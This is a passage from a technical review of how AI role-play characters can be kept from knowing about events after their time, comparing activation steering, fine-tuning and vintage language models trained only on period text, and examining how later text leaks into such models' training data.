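RoleFact changes only the text of the reply, not the model's weights. Its characters still depend heavily on what the model learned in training. When Sadeq and colleagues hid the names in the prompts, the share of supported claims fell from 72% to 56%, slightly below the 58% they got without retrieval. Hiding names may therefore weaken a character's memory of its own past as well as its knowledge of the future.

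### Pushing the model towards refusal

In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) looked inside models to see why they decline some questions and answer others. Models playing Gandalf easily declined questions about Harry Potter. They did much worse on questions about events in Gandalf's own story that he had missed, such as Goldberry's goodbye to Frodo. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4o scored 1.99 on the first kind of question and 1.38 on the second.

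The activations showed a similar difference. Questions from another story formed a group clearly apart from ordinary questions, while questions about events the character missed mostly overlapped with ordinary ones. The model seems to treat a question about a missed event as one it should answer.

The researchers tried to move these questions towards the region where the model refuses. They paired questions that the character should decline with ones it should answer and recorded the activations for both. At each layer, they averaged the differences over N pairs:

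d = (1/N) Σ (h_decline − h_answer)

The vector d is the *rejection direction*. The method sets the vector's most variable components to zero to reduce noise, then uses it to shift the model's activations as it answers. This requires no training, but it needs access to the activations, so it doesn't work with commercial models that builders can only send text to.

The table compares this with fine-tuning all the weights and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. GPT-4o was the judge, and the scores are averages over four small models.

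| Method | Ordinary questions | False premise | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Editing activations | 1.86 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Both kinds of training made the characters worse at ordinary questions, while editing did almost no harm. All three methods produced only small gains, and scores on missed events stayed far below 2.

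Human raters judged the editing less favorably. They scored replies about events the character missed at 1.02 both with and without it, compared with 1.14 for fine-tuning and for LoRA. So editing appears to preserve recall, but its benefit for missed events is doubtful. The test had no separate category for questions about the character's future, which also require the model to recognize that a question about the right story can be outside the character's knowledge.

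### Steering a model towards an era

A direction in the activations can also represent a period of history. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They studied the Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern periods of English and Chinese.

The direction for an era comes from a model's activations on fifteen tasks, such as describing a wedding or explaining how to treat a fever. The model did each task under instructions to speak from that era, then again under modern instructions. Because the tasks are the same, subtracting the average modern activations from the average period ones leaves a vector v for the era. Some versions also mixed in activations from real historical texts, or fitted a smooth curve through the eras to reach points between them.

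While the model answers, the method changes its activations h at a given layer to

h′ = h + λ × ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The vertical bars mean the length of a vector. With λ between 0.05 and 0.15, the push is 5% to 15% as strong as the activations.

To test for leaked knowledge, the researchers asked open questions such as "Who are famous philosophers?" and dated everything the model named. The table shows results for each model's version with the least leakage, averaged over the three older eras.

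| Model | Named things later than the era | Named things from the era or before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 29.9% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0% | 74.0% |

Even with the steering version that worked best for each model, roughly 20% to 30% of the things the model named came from after the chosen era. No version was best for all four models, and the one that produced the smallest share of later items in the base Qwen model produced the largest in Llama and Gemma, at 42.0% and 44.9%. The researchers compared these versions with one another but not with a plain instruction to stay in the period, so it isn't clear that steering works better than a prompt.

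The second column is also a poor measure of how much period knowledge survives, because it is only a share of what the model named. A model that named one medieval philosopher and stopped would score 100%. An and colleagues nevertheless treat the column as a sign of rich recall. In three of the models the two columns add up to less than 100%, perhaps because some replies named nothing that could be dated. These figures can't rule out that steering suppresses knowledge in general, not just later knowledge.

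Steering also changes the language of the answers. When asked how to live a good life, the model steered towards Early Modern English replied "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". Steering it towards Old English produced Old English, which few museum visitors can read. The model even answered a Chinese question in Old English when the researchers used the English direction.

They tried to separate style from knowledge by writing the same statements in the language of different eras. From these they estimated the directions that represent style, then removed those from the era vector:

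v_knowledge = v − (the part of v that lies along the style directions)

Removing style increased leakage in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and steering method, including every one for Llama and Gemma, which suggests that style and knowledge are not independent. The increases were often small, but with one method Gemma's leakage rose from 21.1% to 31.2%. For the base Qwen model, most versions leaked slightly less without style, although leakage about the Old period still rose. Archaic language seems to help keep the model in the period, so having a medieval character speak plain modern English may increase leakage.

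Steering doesn't change the weights, so the later knowledge is available again as soon as the steering stops. The eras are also far too broad for most characters. An and colleagues warn that their curve smooths over abrupt changes, and the probes that Bai and colleagues trained could hardly distinguish years within the same five-year window. The English scheme groups everything since 1700 into one modern era, so it has no direction that separates Marie Curie's lifetime from the present.

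## Using models trained on text of the period

Prompting, filtering, further training and steering all start from a model that has learned what came after the character's time. A builder can instead use a vintage model, which is trained only on text up to a chosen date. But making one takes far more work than writing a prompt, so it matters whether a modern model with a good prompt or a little extra training could do as well.

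*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) compared the three approaches on English prose from 1905 to 1914. The models continued passages from books and answered questions as a writer of the time might, but none played a named character.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and training from scratch

In the first experiment, each model had to continue a passage from a book of that decade. GPT-4o received the publication date and either one or twenty passages of period prose. GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million parameters, continued the same passages. The researchers had trained it only on books from 1880 to 1914, which took 90 hours on eight processors and would have cost about $1,440 at commercial rates. The third model was GPT-4o mini, which they fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages from the decade paired with their real continuations.

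People are not good at dating short passages, so a separate model estimated when each text was written. The researchers then compared the estimated dates for each model's output with those for authentic passages, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the two distributions of estimated dates, M is their average, and KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero if the distributions are identical.

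| Model | Divergence from authentic prose |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one passage | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty passages | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |

Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose, and extra examples didn't help. Asked to continue a 1913 text about photography with "cold light", it wrote about wildlife and "candid human photography". GPT-1914 wrote about collodion and gelatine plates, as a photographer of the time might have done, but gave advice that made little sense, such as that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

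Fine-tuned models scored as well as models trained from scratch, but the model used to date the text probably relies on coarse features of style, so it may not detect beliefs from 1990 in a passage that uses the vocabulary of 1910.

### Anachronisms of belief and imagination

For a harder test, Underwood and colleagues picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopaedia entry on beri-beri, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1. Writers of the time often attributed it to a fungus, so a reply that presents the dietary cause as settled is medically correct but doesn't fit the period.

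Another passage, from 1913, describes sunrise on the Moon as a display of rich colours, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. A modern writer would probably describe hard white light under a black sky. Astronomers in 1913 already knew that the Moon has no air, so the modern description need not contain any fact discovered later. A grader who checks the date of each claim would therefore pass it, even though the image comes from the space age.

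The researchers wrote a question to fit each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about 200 of these pairs for $29.50. They did the fine-tuning five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the questions, so that every question went to a model that hadn't trained on it. Three experts then each judged 120 answers as either plausible for a writer in 1914 or perceptibly anachronistic.

The experts agreed 79.4% of the time, but they called answers plausible about twice as often as not, so many of these agreements could have been chance. Two people who each passed two-thirds of the answers at random would agree on 4/9 + 1/9, or 56%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

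κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.554, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All the experts found the task difficult. They often had to look up what people knew in 1914, and attitudes were even harder to judge. The researchers give the example "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

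In a second test, new experts read four unlabelled answers to each question and had to pick the one from a real period source.

| Source | Rated plausible | Picked as authentic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 80.0% | 30% |
| Authentic passage | not rated | 56% |

The experts found the authentic passage in 83 of 149 trials, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the fine-tuned model's output still differed detectably from authentic text. But they chose wrongly in the other 44% of trials. Similarly, in *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), two humanities scholars mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine output. A builder who asks a historian to review a character should therefore supply real period texts for comparison, and should not treat one expert's verdict on a single reply as final.

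The plausibility ratings are probably too high for the models that had only a prompt, because raters didn't mark down disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which reveal knowledge of the later fact. These disclaimers appeared in up to 20% of outputs, depending on the model.

Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation of the past may require training on period text from the start. Fine-tuning fell short in their human tests, but the experts never judged GPT-1914, so the tests don't show that a model trained that way would have done better.

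### What newer models can do with a prompt

The results for GPT-4o no longer describe the best models. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an Indian nationalist's 1922 history of Indian education. Some questions ask for a passage that could have appeared there, and others ask for a line of dialogue that a character in a period novel might speak. A language model judges the answers by comparing them with the original text and with weaker alternatives.

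The table shows scores out of 100 for writing and for knowledge and inference. It also shows the average error in the apparent date of the prose, where a positive error means the prose sounds too recent. Talkie is a vintage model whose training text ends in 1930.

| Model | Writing | Knowledge | Date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
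| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

With only a prompt, GPT-6 now matches the style of a given year about as closely as a fine-tuned model. The context in the prompt matters a great deal, since GPT-5.4's writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers gave each question the context meant for another.

But GPT-6 still scores well below the real texts, which average 90 on the writing scale. It tends to exaggerate the differences between old and modern prose. In its imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women are excessively pious. The reasoning models could often detect such faults. When Underwood and colleagues showed each model its own weak answers beside the originals, the models picked the original 71% to 84% of the time. Han and colleagues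 found a similar gap between recognising a character's boundary and keeping to it.

*Chronologic* doesn't show how often GPT-6 reveals later facts. Only 62 of its questions ask for something that nobody knew at the time, and the results for those questions are included in the general knowledge score.

Talkie did best on a different measure, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the original text than to the alternatives. On questions about filling a gap in a period passage, Talkie's base version gave the original the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. GPT-6 writes better answers, but Talkie's probabilities match how people of the period wrote more closely than those of the other models in this test.

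The other argument for vintage models is that they avoid hindsight. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare a modern model to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and cannot forget the war that followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this bias. The forecasting tests described earlier support this claim, since an instruction to ignore later events closed only about half of the gap.

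### Building a model that stops in 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of making TypewriterLM, a vintage model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913.

They started with English text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from Harvard Library's digitised books. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. They selected texts by catalogue date and dropped badly scanned books. Then they removed later additions, including library stamps, catalogue numbers, notes about donors, web addresses and editors' credits. About 54 billion tokens remained. Without this cleaning, a model can reproduce the additions, as an earlier model of Victorian London did when it wrote "Digitized by Google".

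Luo and colleagues next built a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from strings of letters that are common in a sample of text, so one from a modern model would contain tokens for words that didn't exist in 1913. They built theirs, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, from their own corpus. They then trained the model on about 140 billion tokens, or roughly two and a half passes through the corpus.

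At this point, TypewriterLM could only continue text. A model needs examples of questions and answers to learn to hold a conversation, and developers normally get these from paid writers or from another language model. Both would bring back modern language. Luo and colleagues therefore took answers from the historical texts and accepted one only if every word w in it satisfied

w ∈ V(p) ∪ A

V(p) is the set of words in the source passage p, and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". Numbers also had to appear in the passage. A program discarded any answer that broke the rule, though it allowed some variation in word endings and some scanning errors.

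Claude Opus wrote questions for a first set of 1,000 answers, and people checked them for knowledge from after the period. Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM to write a question for a given answer and used it to produce 287,860 more pairs, counted after filtering. They tuned one version of the model on the small set plus 30 longer dialogues, and another on the large set.

The strict rule seems to have done little harm to the quality of the replies. A model judge compared the version of TypewriterLM tuned on the small set with GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model trained on answers that a modern model wrote freely, and preferred TypewriterLM's replies on 46.5% of 376 prompts. But the rule restricts words, so it cannot exclude a modern idea expressed in old ones. Modern models also wrote the first questions and helped choose which pairs to keep.

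### Talkie, Ranke-4B and models in other languages

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model with a later cutoff. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because works up to that date had entered the public domain in the United States.

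Talkie's developers were less strict about conversational training than TypewriterLM's. They started with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, whose regular layout makes it easy to extract questions and answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded Talkie's replies during further training, and Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last round of training used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

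Göttlich and colleagues made Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each and training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A researcher can put the same question to models with different cutoffs, or choose the one whose cutoff is closest to a character's date. Göttlich and colleagues report that the models reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of their periods more reliably, but give no measurements in their article.

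Other languages have less text and worse records. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) trained Polish models of up to 349 million parameters on 3.1 billion words published between 1800 and 1918. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained a classical Chinese model with 983 million parameters on books that seemed to date from before 1840, although the collections gave no publication dates.

### How later text gets into the training data

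A vintage model prevents anachronism only if its training text stops at the cutoff. When a user asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, all passed after 1930. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to screen the documents for anachronistic word sequences, but some later text got through. They report that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Roosevelt's presidency, and that the 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

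This kind of temporal leakage can come from a modern document with a wrong date or from an old book with newer material added. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book reissued in 1960 with an updated preface. If a catalogue listed the reissue under its original year, the preface would end up in the training data.

Misleading catalogue dates are a less obvious way for later text to enter the training data. An early version of TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913, correctly explained that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation in the United States. Luo and colleagues traced the reply to a likely source in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The catalogue's main date for an ordinary book is the year of printing, but for a series it may be the year the series began. The *Journal* began in 1789, so a volume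 that mentions Martin Luther King could pass a filter set at 1913. The second version of the model doesn't give quite the same reply, but some later knowledge still leaks through.

In the same way, the model probably learned from a report on American mineral resources, part of a series that began in 1882, that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The researchers couldn't find the source of another leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. Developers who filter training text by date should handle each series separately, checking the year of every volume.

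Scanning can also introduce later facts. Levine and colleagues found that modern image-reading models sometimes invented present-day information while transcribing old pages. Conventional scanning software avoids this but makes many more mistakes. In their experiments, a model trained on its transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%.

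Dating is hardest when a book doesn't state its year. Liu first dated Chinese books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, but the program misread the surname of the writer Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, as the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The training text was supposed to stop at 1840, but when Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names up to that year, it continued with the name of a reign that began in 1851. Liu then rebuilt the corpus with better dating, but a final check still found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840.

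Deleting every document that mentions a year after the period would also remove genuine period text, because such text can refer to future dates and scanning errors can introduce false ones. Kocur found a loan from 1908 that was due for repayment by 1968, and an encyclopaedia in which the scanner had misread 1289 as 1989.

### Reading a low leakage rate

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. They described each event and asked what it was and when it happened. The strict measure required the right year and at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed measure required only the detail. A correct reply about an event before the model's cutoff counts as recall, and one about a later event counts as leakage. The table gives percentages, strict first and relaxed second.

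| Model | Cutoff | Recall of earlier events | Leakage of later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 34.5 / 53.3 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, large tuning set | 1913 | 6.2 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, small tuning set | 1913 | 3.6 / 20.5 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 1900 | 5.6 / 13.5 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Every leakage rate is below 1%, but the rates are less impressive given the models' recall. TimeCapsule, the Victorian model that Grigorian and Yaghoobian made, leaked nothing, but it also failed every strict question about events within its own period, so its zero leakage rate means little.

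Dividing leakage by recall gives a rough correction. On the relaxed measure,

Talkie: 0.9 / 53.3 ≈ 1.7%

TypewriterLM, large tuning set: 0.6 / 20.3 ≈ 3.0%

These would be the shares of later history that the training text covered if the model recalled later events in the text as readily as earlier ones. The true shares could be higher, because later events appear in only a few stray volumes, so the text mentions them much less often and the model may recall them less readily. The strict figures are too small for this calculation, since TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one reply out of 1,168.

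The correction also suggests that leakage will rise as vintage models improve. Talkie recalled far more than the smaller models and, on the relaxed measure, leaked the most. A larger model trained on the same text would probably recall more from the misdated volumes.

A second measure doesn't depend on whether the model can answer questions. Luo and colleagues gave each model a description of an event and its year, and calculated how improbable the model found the text:

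bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text. For TypewriterLM's base version, L averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. For Talkie's base version, the averages were 1.14 and about 1.61. Later history was therefore much less predictable to both models, as it should be. But these averages cover hundreds of events and could easily hide a few later ones that the model had learned about.

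Such tests can also show where a model's knowledge really ends. Liu's Chinese model has a nominal cutoff of 1840, but its predictions grew gradually less accurate for text about events from around 1820 onwards, because the court records in its corpus end that year. A vintage model's knowledge may therefore not be equally good for every year up to its cutoff.

### Why Lincoln still knows too much

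Even a model with a clean cutoff can know too much if the cutoff is later than the moment when the character is speaking. Talkie's training text runs to 1930, and by then people had been writing about Abraham Lincoln's death for 65 years. If a user sets the conversation in March 1861, Lincoln shouldn't know that the Civil War is about to begin, how it will end or that an actor will shoot him, but Talkie could reveal all three. TimeCapsule's cutoff of 1875 is also too late. A model with a cutoff in early 1861 would avoid the problem, but it would have less text to learn from and very little about Lincoln as president.

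Talkie doesn't consistently answer as if it were 1930 either. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when the historian Benjamin Breen tested it before its release, asking it 100 times what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. When asked who was president, it sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, but one reply named James Buchanan, with Lincoln as his expected successor.

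Talkie's predictions can be just as hard to date. The Decoder reports that it predicted steamships would link London and New York in ten days by 2026, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. It also called a second world war unlikely, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", and then listed conflicts that might cause one. The reply about war does fit the interwar years. A builder who uses Talkie for a character still has to state the date in the prompt and test whether the replies fit it.

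Breen calls "Chat with Abraham Lincoln" a ruse, even with a model trained on text of the period. No training text gives a model access to Lincoln's private experience of depression, so the model's answer to a question about it is historical fiction. Breen sees more promise in using such models to explore what a period took for granted, such as which authorities a seventeenth-century scholar would cite about volcanoes.

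A training cutoff does little to stop a fictional character from knowing the plot of a story published before it. Arthur Conan Doyle published *A Study in Scarlet* in 1887, so a model trained on books up to 1913 may well have learned the whole plot. Its Inspector Lestrade could speak flawless Victorian English at the Lauriston Gardens crime scene and still name Jefferson Hope as the murderer. The builder would have to restrict Lestrade's knowledge with the same methods used for a modern model, and a weaker model may follow those restrictions less reliably.

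The training text also represents some people much better than others. When Breen asked Talkie 70 times about its age, profession and home, most of the replies described men, many of them in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. TypewriterLM's corpus comes almost entirely from American and British sources. A Marie Curie played by TypewriterLM would be based mainly on what English-speaking writers had published about her by 1913, and might reflect little of what she read in Polish or French.

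### Modern habits, old prejudices and weaker conversation

Training a vintage model to converse can reintroduce some of the modern influences that were kept out of its original training text. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's grading inevitably shaped Talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote listicles, the numbered lists typical of websites. Breen also thinks that the etiquette manuals used in tuning, one of them from 1859, shifted Talkie's manner from the 1920s towards the late Victorian period.

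Modern values may also leak into a vintage model, and Luo and colleagues say this is hard to detect because someone has to elicit and judge specific replies. A model that keeps the values of its sources also keeps their prejudices. Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie can offend its users, and Kocur's Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements. The app that gave Heinrich Himmler a conscience had the opposite fault. A historian may need to see the prejudice, but a school would have to decide in advance how to handle it.

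Vintage models are also less capable. On an easy multiple-choice test of school science, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and Talkie 55.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, scored 77.4%. Some of the gap in such comparisons comes from the language of the tests. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite part of a common-sense test in 19th-century prose. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Talkie, which has about three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, came close to it on the rewritten questions with 52.3%.

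A strange reply from a weak model may reflect the model's ignorance, so it isn't good evidence of how people of the time thought. TimeCapsule described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", and Grigorian and Yaghoobian value such replies as clues to how Victorians connected ideas. But in the nineteenth century a computer was a person who did calculations, and an educated Victorian could simply have said so.

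Models trained on period text are particularly weak in long conversations. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict the model's moral judgements. They built the experiment around short prediction tasks partly because Talkie is less able to stay coherent over a long exchange. After talking with Talkie, participants lowered their rating of how much people 100 years ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. Those who used GPT-5.5 lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39.

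Talking with a vintage model can therefore change what people believe about the past, although Yakura and colleagues stress that its replies don't establish what people of the time believed. They also point out that the cutoff has to hold for the whole system the user interacts with. If a museum connects Talkie to a modern encyclopaedia through retrieval, or puts a modern biography of Lincoln in the prompt, it gives the model the later knowledge that its training left out.
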